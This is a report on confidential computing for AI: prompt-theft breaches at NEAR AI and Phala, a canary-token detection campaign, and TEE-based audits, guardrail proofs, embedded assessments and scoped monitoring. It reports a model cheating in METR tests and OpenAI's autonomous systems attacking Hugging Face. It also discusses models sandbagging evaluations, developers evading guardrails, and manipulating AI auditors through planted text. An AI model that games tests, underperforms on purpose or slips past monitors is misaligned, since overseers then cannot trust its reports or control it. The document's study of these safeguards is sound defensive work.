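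According to Miller, Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection, and a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported that Phala's live traffic passed through software left in a development mode. The breach also involved Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Adding more monitoring tools around sealed systems would likewise create more systems to defend.

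A user's software should catch this kind of mistake when it checks the attestation. But most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, a company that offers a single interface to many models and forwards each request to a provider running the chosen one. Users who reached Phala this way depended on others to check the attestation. Dragos, the security company behind the planted-secret campaign described below, warns that each company in such a chain can see the whole prompt and answer.

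Phala had already dealt with a separate incident in the summer. According to its *Post-Mortem* (2026), a fault in its authorisation checks let an attacker change other customers' confidential virtual machines between 31 May and 1 June. Phala fixed the fault, reversed the changes and banned the accounts involved. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) advised affected customers to replace their machines and any secrets stored in the machines' encrypted settings, because the attacker "may have accessed" them.

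### What the investigators could establish

NEAR AI's investigators could tell precisely what the intruder took from systems outside the TEE. The intruder downloaded names, email addresses and some billing information for about 100 users of a discontinued chat service. The intruder also retrieved chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents, which ran on an older system without TEE protection. NEAR AI cancelled two customers' access keys because they had appeared in logs.

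All the report says about the TEE is that on 8 November the intruder "could also have observed" requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them. It doesn't say how many requests passed through the server or whether the intruder copied any. Ordinary systems keep records of who downloaded what, but a service that promises not to keep prompts has much less to check afterward. Restarting a protected machine with repaired software also erases its memory, and NEAR AI does not mention saving that memory first.

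The gap affects users as well as investigators. NEAR AI notified users if it had confirmed that the intruder reached their account details or agents. The report doesn't mention a separate warning to people whose confidential requests were on the server. If the company keeps no record linking requests to customers, it may not know whom to warn.

An inspection agent like 00SEVen, which lets the owner of a confidential virtual machine read its memory, might have preserved better evidence. But the owner here is NEAR AI, and users bought the service partly to keep NEAR AI out. The agent would have given the company the access it promises not to have. A narrower monitor could report that unexpected code had started without revealing any prompts.

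NEAR AI seems to have acted quickly. Miller dates the intruder's activity to 6–8 November, and the report dated 9 November describes the forensic review as complete. The report does not explain how the company noticed the intrusion. Since the intruder moved from the inference server to ordinary internal systems, the company may have first detected it there. Tighter network limits could have contained the damage. NVIDIA's default set-up, for example, lets a protected machine connect only to a few approved services.

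Phala apparently learned of its breach from outsiders. Miller links the breach to a campaign in which HD Moore, a security researcher at Dragos, found signs of breaches at three AI providers. None of the three knew until the researchers told them. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenRouter Boots Three AI Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* that the earliest breach began in mid-July. Dragos did not name the companies, so that date may not be Phala's.

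### Planted secrets

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports the results of planting canary tokens in about two million prompts. A canary token is a secret that looks valuable but that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use is a sign that someone has read the prompt.

The campaign ran from July to November. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, describes how it worked:

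1. The researchers created a unique secret, such as an access key for an empty Amazon cloud account, a server password or a web address that nobody else knew.
2. They put it in one prompt, sent that prompt to one provider and never used the secret again.
3. They watched the accounts and servers to which the secrets led.
4. If someone used a secret, the researchers looked up where they had sent it and so knew which provider's service had leaked it.

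The method doesn't require access to the provider's machines or the provider's cooperation, so it works equally well whether or not the model runs in a TEE. It tests the promise that matters to the user, that nobody else reads the prompt. It doesn't show how the secret got out, so after an alarm, someone with access to the provider's systems still has to find the cause. In Phala's case, the cause included a server in the wrong mode.

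It also misses thieves who read prompts without using what they find. Suppose an intruder copies 1% of a provider's requests and tries one in ten of the keys they contain (invented figures). Each planted key then has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the intruder. A tester who sends 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of at least one alarm, and sending 5,000 raises that to 99%. This assumes a steady rate of theft, which is not always realistic. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the campaign, says that at one provider somebody took every request the researchers sent during a few short periods. Within hours, someone had tried some of the keys. A tester who sent all the prompts on another day could have missed that breach, and the one at NEAR AI lasted three days at most. Regular testing is therefore more useful than a single large test.

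How much an alarm proves also depends on the type of secret. Someone who logs in with a planted key has read the prompt and acted on it. A visit to a planted web address is weaker evidence, because automated software may have followed the link. After OpenRouter published the findings, the Chinese AI company MiniMax said this had happened. Its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, logged them and visited some of them. MiniMax turned the mechanism off on the affected routes and deleted the stored addresses. It reported that, apart from those visits, it had found no disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties in the requests it checked. If so, the visits came from a security tool rather than a thief, but the tool had still stored and visited addresses from requests marked for zero data retention (ZDR).

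The campaign also caught people who read prompts on purpose. On one discount market, which Dragos did not name, the seller offering the lowest price gets the request and can turn on logging to keep it. The sellers the researchers traced had tried to log in to the test servers and appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. They were not running attested TEEs, but their login attempts show that planted secrets can expose a dishonest operator as well as a careless one, provided the operator uses what it steals.

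Planted secrets could help a provider detect the theft of its customers' prompts, but not misuse by the customers themselves. Days before its breach, NEAR AI published a post explaining why its "uncensored" cybersecurity models were open to every account, though the company says it enforces limits elsewhere. If a customer used those models to break into a hospital, NEAR AI would need checks inside the TEE or outside evidence, such as a complaint from the victim, to detect it.

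### OpenRouter's response

On 22 November, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reported that the company had removed three providers and notified all customers who might have been affected. OpenRouter also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model). Some of these removals were precautionary. The findings did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself.

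OpenRouter is now adapting the researchers' method to run similar tests continuously. It is also checking network paths to find providers that forward requests to third parties, and it wants evidence from a provider before restoring an endpoint's ZDR status. These checks are better than relying on a provider's written policy. But continuous testing may be harder to keep secret, and a provider that recognises a test has a reason to behave well during it. OpenRouter would have to make its test prompts look like ordinary customers' requests.

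As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller reports that Phala was apparently one of them, relying on a post on X. The three removed providers may not be the same three that Dragos found breached. OpenRouter's page links to a notice from another provider, Together, about leaked prompts from June and July, but Miller does not list Together among the three removed.

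OpenRouter could stop sending work to Phala's machines, though it could not inspect them or switch them off. Miller reports that OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) a day, which was most of Phala's traffic. OpenRouter sent nothing to Phala after 11 November, eight days before Dragos published its findings. An intermediary with that much influence can act on outside evidence alone, but it cannot cut off customers who go directly to the provider.

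### How volunteers audit an attested service

Phala and NEAR AI publish much of the software they run in TEEs, so outsiders can check it without working for either company. According to Miller, volunteers do this by comparing several public records:

1. The provider publishes its source code and the fingerprint of each finished version.
2. The auditor requests an attestation from the running service and compares its measurement with the published fingerprints.
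3. The auditor looks for gaps in what the measurement covers, meaning anything the host could change that would affect what runs, or what it can reach, without showing up in the attestation.
4. Public logs keep old attestations and a history of code changes. An auditor can use them to check what ran on an earlier date, even if the provider has since replaced it.

The third step takes the most skill. For example, the security company Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's private AI service loaded some configuration files after the hardware had taken its measurement, so an insider at Meta could have changed what the system ran without changing the measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, including eight of high severity, and explains how Meta fixed the most notable ones.

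After a breach, the same records help investigators work out when a weakness appeared and which versions contained it. They are the main evidence that the TEE itself provides, and they complement the other sources:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public code and settings | Whether the software had a weakness | Whether anyone exploited it |
| Stored attestations | Which version the host loaded, and when | What an intruder did after it started |
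| Logs from systems outside the TEE | What an intruder took from those systems | What they read inside the TEE |
| A planted secret that someone uses | That somebody read that prompt | How they got it |

Attackers can also read published code. Anyone who knew what to look for could see from NEAR AI's public settings that the password was missing, although the company's report doesn't explain how the intruder found the weakness. Keeping the settings secret might have delayed the intruder, but it would also have prevented outsiders from warning the company. NEAR AI has decided to keep its code, dependencies and settings public.

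### What the reviewers found and missed

The best-documented reviews of NEAR AI come from teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for the service. It has reviewed all of the dozens of software images NEAR AI has released since July. In August, teemoon reported that SGLang's administrative functions required no password. In September, it added that only one piece of NEAR AI's own software stood between those functions and outside requests.

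The audits missed two other flaws that the break-in also required. On its page about the incident, teemoon acknowledges that its audits "recorded the open door" but did not find the rest. Still, the August warning was specific, and NEAR AI had about three months to set a password, which it could have done without knowing about the other flaws. The company's report doesn't mention teemoon's reviews, so it is unclear whether anyone there had read them. Anyone who had might still have considered the password a low priority as long as other software seemed to be keeping outsiders away.

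The reviewers of Venice, a company that resells private inference, did worse. NEAR AI had promoted its joint service with Venice by saying, "Instead of trusting the system, you can verify it." Volunteers tried to verify it in four reviews since March, but they missed an encryption flaw that could have let Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, read the model's answers. A researcher who goes by KTibow reported the flaw in November. Miller does not describe any theft that used it, but the flaw undermined Venice's claim that nobody could keep the conversations.

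Miller admits that one of the four reviews was his own. Two others were by Juraj Bednar, who had built software for encrypting requests to Venice. If each review had an independent 50% chance of finding the flaw, all four would have missed it only about 6% of the time. But all four examined the same code, and people who approach a system in the same way tend to overlook the same things. KTibow approached it differently, having written a series tracing which companies actually run the models that other services resell.

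None of these reviews can establish why a flaw exists. A missing password looks the same in the code whether a developer forgot it or left it out on purpose. Nothing suggests that anyone at NEAR AI or Venice acted deliberately, and NEAR AI published the settings that revealed its mistake. But if reviewers can miss honest mistakes for months while looking for them, they should not expect to find every weakness that somebody has tried to hide.

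More reviewers would help, particularly if providers had to respond to them. The only professional audit Miller knows of for the software behind these services is zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack, a shared component that NEAR AI, Phala and, through them, Venice rely on. He knows of no private inference provider with a bug bounty (a standing offer to pay people who report flaws) that covers this software. For now, a volunteer who finds a flaw can publish it, as teemoon did in August, but an attacker may read the report before the company does.

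## Auditing a model inside sealed hardware

The volunteers who reviewed NEAR AI and Phala could check the software around the models, but they learned little about how the models themselves behave. Testing a private company's model usually requires one side to trust the other. An auditor who receives the weights could leak them, and a developer who receives the test questions could train the model to pass. A TEE can avoid this problem by running the auditor's test on the developer's model without showing either side what the other supplied.

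### A test that neither side can read

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out a full protocol for such a test. The team, from the University of Cambridge, assumes that the developer won't share its weights, that the auditor will show its questions only to a regulator, and that neither side trusts whoever runs the machine. An audit goes like this:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test, which consists of some audit code and a set of questions.
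2. A TEE starts from a published software image, and both sides check its attestation before they send anything.
3. The developer encrypts the model's weights for the TEE and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the code and questions.
4. The TEE computes a fingerprint of each upload. It then runs the test in a sandbox, an inner compartment that stops faulty or hostile audit code from interfering with the rest of the program.
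5. The audit code produces one overall result, such as a percentage. The TEE signs a statement linking this result to the fingerprints of the model and the test, publishes it in a public log and shuts down.
6. When the developer later offers the model to users, it loads the weights into another TEE. That TEE compares their fingerprint with the one in the log and stops if they differ.
7. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result. A user who gets a harmful answer can show this to a regulator as evidence that the test missed something.

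The public sees only a fingerprint of the test, so it has to trust the auditor's and regulator's judgment that the questions are worth asking. The developer learns its score but not the questions, so the auditor can reuse them on the next model. The audit code can release only one overall result, so it can leak little of the weights. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users might still extract information about the model through its answers.

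The protocol also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model. It doesn't guarantee a result, since the host can still stop the test. An auditor should therefore keep a list of tests that started and ask about any that never produced a result.

### What the prototype measured

The team tested a small version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, which Meta has made openly available. They ran it in AWS Nitro Enclaves, a TEE that can hold a whole virtual machine despite the name. The TEE had no GPU, so the model ran on ordinary processors. The team compressed the weights to 4 bits each to save memory.

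The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and XSum consists of texts to summarize briefly. ToxicChat, the only one that tests safety in the usual sense, contains real users' messages, some of which try to provoke toxic answers.

| | In the TEE | Same number of processor cores, no TEE | GPU, uncompressed model, no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
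| Correct exam answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The TEE itself hardly changed the scores, but each token cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost on the processors without a TEE. Generating 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours in the TEE and eight minutes on the GPU.

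Most of that gap comes from the missing GPU. The TEE slowed the processors by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because the team had to rent a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with confidential GPUs to cost as little as five times the price of ordinary inference. Asad and Grunseid's measurements on newer chips suggest that even this estimate was too high, so cost is no longer a good reason to reject sealed audits.

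The small number of questions is a bigger weakness. A toxicity rate of 2.4% means 12 toxic answers out of 500, and with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 4.2%. The signature proves that nobody changed the count, but it doesn't make the estimated rate more precise.

### From the tested model to the deployed one

Step 6 is the most valuable part of the protocol. Without it, a developer could submit a well-behaved model for testing and offer its customers a different one. But the step works only if the public service also runs in a TEE and somebody checks its attestations. If the service runs on ordinary servers, users can't verify that the model answering them is the one that received the signed score.

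Every update to the model changes its fingerprint and so needs a new audit. The extra work is limited because the test runs automatically and the auditor doesn't have to write new questions each time.

Compression creates a harder problem. If the full model is too large for the TEE, the protocol lets the developer create a compressed version inside a TEE, which signs a statement that the compressed model came from the full one. The auditor then tests the compressed model, and the developer deploys the full one. Schnabl and colleagues treat the compressed model as a valid approximation of the full one, but the signature doesn't prove that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the uncompressed model scored more than seven percentage points higher on the exam questions, although other settings also differed. If the exam had been about making biological weapons, testing the compressed model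 would have understated the danger of the full one.

Besides the weights, the attestation of the live service has to cover the standing instructions, the safety filter and any internet access, because the same model may behave differently if these change.

Even if an attestation perfectly matches the audited model, it shows only what one particular machine is running. A company could offer that model to the public while its own staff use a more capable one that no outsider has tested.

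### What a passing score leaves open

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind. A test with 500 such requests has only a 39% chance of catching it. If the model passes all 500, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 6,000 failures per million such requests.

This assumes that the model behaves the same during the test as in use. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations. Keeping the questions secret stops the developer from training on them, but the model still has to read them and may recognise that it is being tested.

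A human evaluator can also notice that a score is misleading. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, with access to the model's raw chain of thought. METR found that the measurement depended heavily on what its staff detected, which was reportedly cheating, and on how they treated it. Scoring code fixed in advance and sealed in a TEE would have published a number with no sign that it was open to dispute.

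Sealed audits can give outside evaluators more access to a model than they usually get. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research group GovAI. In the Cambridge protocol, the audit code runs next to the weights, so it could in principle also examine the model's internal activity, although the prototype only sent the model questions.

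However, someone has to write each examination in advance. Anthropic's investigators could design new experiments as their theories about the models' break-ins developed, but an auditor who receives only a percentage has little to base a theory on.

### An AI auditor that answers yes or no

Some of an outsider's questions can't be answered with a score, such as whether a company's training code matches its safety report. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes putting an AI auditor in the TEE to read private material and answer questions about it. Rowstron, who works at the British research agency ARIA, tested the system on software projects rather than AI models.

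The owner of the material first computes a fingerprint of every file and signs the list, so it can't change a file during the audit. The outsider's own AI agent splits a broad question into small ones. For each one, the auditor searches and reads the files, then replies "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The outsider gets this reply and a signed certificate but no explanation. The auditor's reasoning goes into a log that only the owner can decrypt, for instance to show to a court.

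The system also keeps a record that neither side can rewrite. After each exchange, the auditor and the owner compute a new fingerprint from the previous fingerprint, the request and the reply, and both sign it. Changing an old exchange would change every later fingerprint.

Limiting the replies protects the owner's secrets. If each reply is one of four options, it carries at most two bits of information, so 40 questions can reveal no more than 80 bits, too few to disclose a 256-bit encryption key. The limit applies to each session, so the owner also has to restrict how many sessions an outsider can have.

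Rowstron first had the system audit its own code. The audit showed that the software did not yet enforce the limits on the number of questions described in an early draft of the paper. Rowstron then tried the system on 21 published research projects, asking five questions about each. These audits took between 20 and 85 minutes.

The system did well when comparing code with a specific document. When the outsider's agent had the correct paper, the answer in 37 of 42 cases was that the code implemented the paper and could have produced its results. Rowstron checked the five exceptions and judged them correct. One project, for example, lacked the operating system changes that its paper described. When the agent had a randomly chosen wrong paper, all 42 answers were "no". This test would catch an auditor that approves everything, but it was easy because the wrong papers described entirely different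 systems.

The system was much less reliable on the other three questions, which did not depend on the paper:

| Question | Answers that changed between the two runs |
|---|---|
| Is the code complete and tested? | 6 of 21 |
| Is it production or prototype quality? | 4 of 21 |
| Is its cryptography correct? | 8 of 21 |

That makes 18 changes in 63 answers, or 29%. Rowstron reports less than 20%, which matches these counts only if the total includes the 42 answers about the papers. The cryptography question most resembles a real security audit, and its answers were the least stable, flipping between yes and no in five projects.

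As a further check, Rowstron gave Google's coding tool Gemini CLI full access to the same projects. It disagreed with 11 of the 105 answers, all on those three questions. In one project, the sealed auditor had judged the code complete and tested, but Gemini CLI found that the source files were empty shells. In two others, the auditor had reported insecure home-made cryptography that Gemini CLI could not find. An outsider who receives only one-word replies cannot notice such mistakes. Agreement on the other 94 answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because both systems used Google models that may make the same mistakes, and Rowstron did not check every answer by hand.

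None of these tests used a real TEE. Rowstron emulated one on an ordinary computer, and the auditor sent what it read to a Gemini model over the internet. The results are therefore evidence about the AI's judgement, but they don't test whether the system keeps material secret. Running the auditor's model through a confidential inference service could avoid showing the material to a model provider.

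Rowstron also acknowledges that a dishonest owner could manipulate the auditor through text in the files, and that preventing this is not feasible without making the audits worse. The system instead relies on deterrence, because the owner has to plant the text before the audit begins and the signed record preserves the evidence. The outsider can also ask the auditor to look for signs of manipulation. But the owner holds the key to the detailed log, so to read it an outsider would need a reason for suspicion and the legal power to demand access.

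### Proof that a safety check ran

A guardrail is a program that checks an AI system's inputs, actions or answers and blocks those that break its rules. Many developers advertise one, but users of an online agent can't tell whether the guardrail is running. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use attestation to prove that the guardrail ran, without judging the agent itself.

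The developer loads a public program containing the guardrail into a TEE, which measures it. The developer then loads a private agent, which can reach its language model only through the guardrail. The TEE signs a statement containing the program's measurement and a fingerprint of the answer, usually together with the user's message. A user can compare the measurement with the published code to confirm that the guardrail processed this particular answer.

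The team, from the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, built a prototype that used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on GPT-5.1. They altered the guardrail's code in ten trials, the signed statement in 100, and the answer in 100, and the check detected every change.

Generating an answer took 25 to 38% longer in the TEE, and the guardrails took 28 to 30% longer. Signing added a tenth of a second. The server cost about $138 a month, 18.5 times the roughly $7.50 for the server an OpenClaw agent would normally need, because the whole system has to fit in protected memory. Most businesses could afford this, though a hobbyist might not.

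The guardrails often made mistakes, so a user could hold a valid proof for an answer that a guardrail should have blocked. Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Loki, which checks facts by searching the web, caught 81% of the false answers, but 29% of its warnings were false alarms.

Jin and colleagues write that nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety. According to their paper, it does not establish:

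- that the guardrail's judgement was right
- that the developer hasn't found a way to fool the guardrail, whose code is public
- that the program around the guardrail has no flaw that would let the private agent bypass it
- that outside services are trustworthy, which matters because the prototype sent its requests to the language model and to Llama Guard over the internet

In the team's Telegram demonstration, the signed statement also leaves out the user's question, so it proves that the guardrail checked the answer but doesn't show what the user asked.

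To reduce these risks, Jin and colleagues suggest allowing the developer to add only text instructions, not code that could interfere with the guardrail. They also want users to ask for proof of a guardrail that independent researchers consider good practice. The method is most useful against careless developers who set up a check wrongly or switch it off to save money, but a dishonest developer can run the check faithfully and look for its weaknesses.

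### When a valid signature is misleading

Researchers have broken the protections of some TEEs through physical access to the machine. An attestation may then look genuine even though the machine never ran the code or model it describes.

This is a more serious problem for audits than for most uses of confidential computing. A hospital that rents a confidential virtual machine is guarding against a cloud company that has little to gain from attacking it. In an audit, the developer may own the machine and have a strong reason to want a false result. High-stakes audits should therefore run in a building that the developer does not control, with its own guards and access records.

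Attestations also identify the firmware, so an auditor can reject machines with a known flaw. When researchers discover a new flaw, the auditor can use the public log to find the tests that ran on affected machines and repeat them. Neither step helps while only the attacker knows about the flaw.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' TEEs. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each of three TEEs, independently of the others. If readers accept only a result that all three confirm, the chance of a successful forgery falls to one in 8,000. But each TEE has to hold a copy of the model and the questions, so the chance that at least one TEE leaks them rises to 14%, and a developer with a valuable model may reasonably refuse to take that risk.

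A genuine signature can also cover too little, as it did in the WhatsApp and NEAR AI cases. An auditor has to check what the measurement includes and whether the program can change once it is running.

### Assessors inside the company

OpenAI's latest approach is to bring outside evaluators to the model. In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would send staff. The arrangements include a secure environment on OpenAI's premises.

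Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will look for signs in training, testing and internal use that models try to undermine the company's control over them. They will also examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

METR plans to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run and adjust its searches and experiments as it learns more, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A fixed test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) does not allow this flexibility. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings,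 but mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. From early December, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They will use OpenAI-provided devices and can read raw chains of thought and many old transcripts. They will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, which an audit of public services would miss. Transluce isn't taking payment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request.

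| | Attestable Audits | Transluce's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessors see | One result from a test written in advance | Models, chains of thought, transcripts and internal tests |
| What they can do about a surprise | Write another test | Look further and ask OpenAI for more access |
| Who can keep findings from the public | Whoever runs the machine, by stopping the test | OpenAI, by requesting redactions, and for internal-only models altogether |
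| How readers know which model it was | A fingerprint that the deployed model must match | They rely on the report |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

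The limits on conversations may be the most damaging. Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and an evaluator who doesn't know that a dataset or internal tool exists can't ask to see it. Even when an employee reveals something, Apollo Research can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

The assessors did win some protection against OpenAI quietly suppressing their findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI turned down, and will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These terms are better than METR's in June, when OpenAI's communications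 and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

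## Monitors whose scope the monitored party can verify

The assessors at OpenAI can ask for more access, but a customer whose conversations an AI company monitors usually can't even find out what the monitor is looking for. Rinberg's *Auditor in a box*, a post about AI tools for auditing, points out that a program that searches chats for biological weapons could search them for political opinions just as easily. Only the written description of what to flag would change, and the customer never sees it.

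*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a short paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes fixing that description in advance. The AI company could search a customer's conversations only for things both sides had agreed on, and the customer could verify this.

### A plan that both sides sign

Rinberg describes how the method, called Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring, would work for a customer that wants zero data retention (ZDR):

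1. The customer and the AI company write a plan. It lists the kinds of question the company may ask, the form of the answers and the smallest group that an answer may describe. Each step is either fixed code or an instruction to a named open model, and both sides sign every step.
2. A TEE creates a pair of encryption keys and publishes the public key with its attestation. The hardware seals the private key, so that only the same program on the same chip can recover it after a restart.
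3. The AI company encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores it. The company has no key that opens the stored records.
4. To monitor, the company sends the TEE the plan, the encrypted records and its questions. An open model inside compares each question with the agreed policy. If a question falls outside the policy, the TEE never runs it.
5. The TEE runs the permitted questions on the decrypted records. Fixed code then searches the results for personal details and enforces the minimum group size. After a last check against the policy, the company receives the answer.

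Any change to the plan needs new signatures from both sides. A ledger that nobody can rewrite records the plans, signatures and verdicts, but not the conversations.

Unlike ordinary ZDR, this lets the company look for patterns across many conversations. Rinberg calls it "ZDR-lite" and acknowledges that the records exist and could leak, though only in encrypted form. The AI company holds the records but can't read them, and the customer knows which questions the company may ask. This is almost the reverse of Anthropic's and OpenAI's schemes, in which the customer holds the records but can't verify what the monitors do with them.

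### One test question

In the worked example, which does not involve misuse, a user uploads a batch of her own chat messages, and a fictional AI company may ask only what percentage of her conversations are about work and what percentage are personal. The TEE checks the question, sorts the conversations and releases only the totals, with a minimum group size of three.

The prototype runs example plans from start to finish in a real TEE, a confidential virtual machine from the company Tinfoil. Neither Rinberg nor the paper's abstract gives figures for accuracy, speed or cost. Sorting work chats from personal ones is also much easier than recognising an attack split into innocent-looking requests. The project includes a tool for comparing false alarms with missed cases, so the two sides could test a classifier before signing.

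Rinberg acknowledges that anyone can sign in to the prototype as both parties and see each side's data, that a restart may erase the plans, and that nobody has seriously tried to break the prototype. The example shows that the steps fit together, but it is not yet evidence that the method can detect misuse or withstand a dishonest participant.

### What the signatures leave open

The paper's guarantee that the TEE never evaluates out-of-scope questions depends on a language model recognising them. If the model wrongly accepts a question, the TEE will run it. The limit on output is firmer because ordinary code can enforce it. For example, a plan could allow only one yes-or-no answer per run. With one run an hour, the company would receive 8,760 bits a year, or about 1,100 characters of text, which is too little to copy out the customer's records. But a single bit can reveal whether a particular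 employee is ill, so the customer still relies on the scope check and the minimum group size to protect secrets like that.

The two sides also have to decide how broad the plan should be. If it names specific kinds of attack, the company needs a new signature whenever attackers try something else. If it allows questions about "cybersecurity", the company can adapt quickly but can also ask things the customer never had in mind.

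A more serious gap is that the AI company handles the conversation before encrypting it. Unless the model also runs in a TEE, the company could keep a readable copy and search it however it liked. The attestation proves that the agreed monitoring happened, but not that no other monitoring did. Rinberg discusses this problem for a related use, in which an outside auditor sets up a recurring question and receives a one-bit answer each week. The question might be whether a company trains on its models' chains of thought. The auditor would need access to the company's wider systems and would have to keep returning to make sure the check was still connected and to look for new questions. A bank might be able to demand that, but most customers could not.

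A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Auditor in a box* similarly worries that a party that submits its own data can tamper with it, and would prefer the TEE to query the data centre directly.

Either side might also try to mislead the model, and if the model is open, they can practise on a copy. Rinberg suggests that the plan could list several approved models, with the TEE choosing one at random for each run. Rinberg also suggests letting each side add its own filter, which the other can't inspect, provided the filter can only read the data and can send out very little. The commenter asks whether a closed model would be harder to fool, but notes that an untrusted model could leak information through its verdicts. One answer might be a majority vote among five models from companies in five countries.

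A flagged customer can appeal within a limited time by correcting an error in the data or proposing a second question that would clear up the mistake, for instance by showing that what looked like a public figure's name is an internal product name. The TEE evaluates the appeal under signed instructions. The ledger also records failed appeals, so a customer who keeps trying small changes until one works leaves a record of the earlier attempts.

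This improves on appeals under OpenAI's scheme, because a hospital could clear itself without showing patient records to anyone at the AI company. But Rinberg goes too far in arguing that wrongly flagged customers will always have evidence to clear themselves, and that more false alarms are therefore acceptable. A doctor who asks a single question about a dangerous infection may have no context to show that it was legitimate. And if a detector raised 10,000 false alerts, as in the invented example for OpenAI, customers would have to file 10,000 appeals.

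### Safety checks for every request

Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring needs two willing parties. Gloria Z (2026) considers a compulsory version in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. The post came out of a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants international limits on dangerous AI. Its views are not necessarily MIRI's.

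This proposal would require every request to a model to pass through access controls, safety filters and logging inside a TEE. A second private AI system would decide how to handle requests that a filter flagged. Auditors would request attestations to confirm that the approved software was running, as a user's app already does when it connects to a private AI service. They would not need to read any chats. Jin and colleagues' Proof-of-Guardrail lets developers provide similar evidence voluntarily, but this proposal would require it by law.

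Age limits could work the same way. A third party could check a user's age and issue a cryptographic proof, so the AI service would know the user was old enough without learning who they were.

Gloria Z argues that this is more realistic than it sounds because Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil already build much of the technology for commercial reasons. The proposal would still ask a lot of everyone involved:

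| Who | What they would have to do |
|---|---|
| Chip makers | Let outsiders audit their designs, protect chips against physical tampering, and guard the keys that certify them |
| Data-centre operators | Obtain attestations from every chip and account for all the computing it does |
| AI companies | Let auditors confirm that the running program matches the reviewed source code, include every relevant setting in the measurement, and accept no user data until the attestation passes |

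The hardest problem for chip makers is the certification keys. Anyone who controls them could produce a valid-looking attestation for software that never ran, without owning a chip. *Mind the Gap*, a post about the limits of attestation, describes a protocol that adds the data-centre operator as a second source of trust. This protocol should help when an outsider has tampered with a machine, but much less when the operator is the suspect.

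Gloria Z hopes that chip makers will move towards open designs. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* replies that a law could require chip makers to show their designs to experts under confidentiality agreements, and that the Linux kernel would be harder to audit than the hardware. The commenter may be right about the designs, but auditing them doesn't show who has copied the keys.

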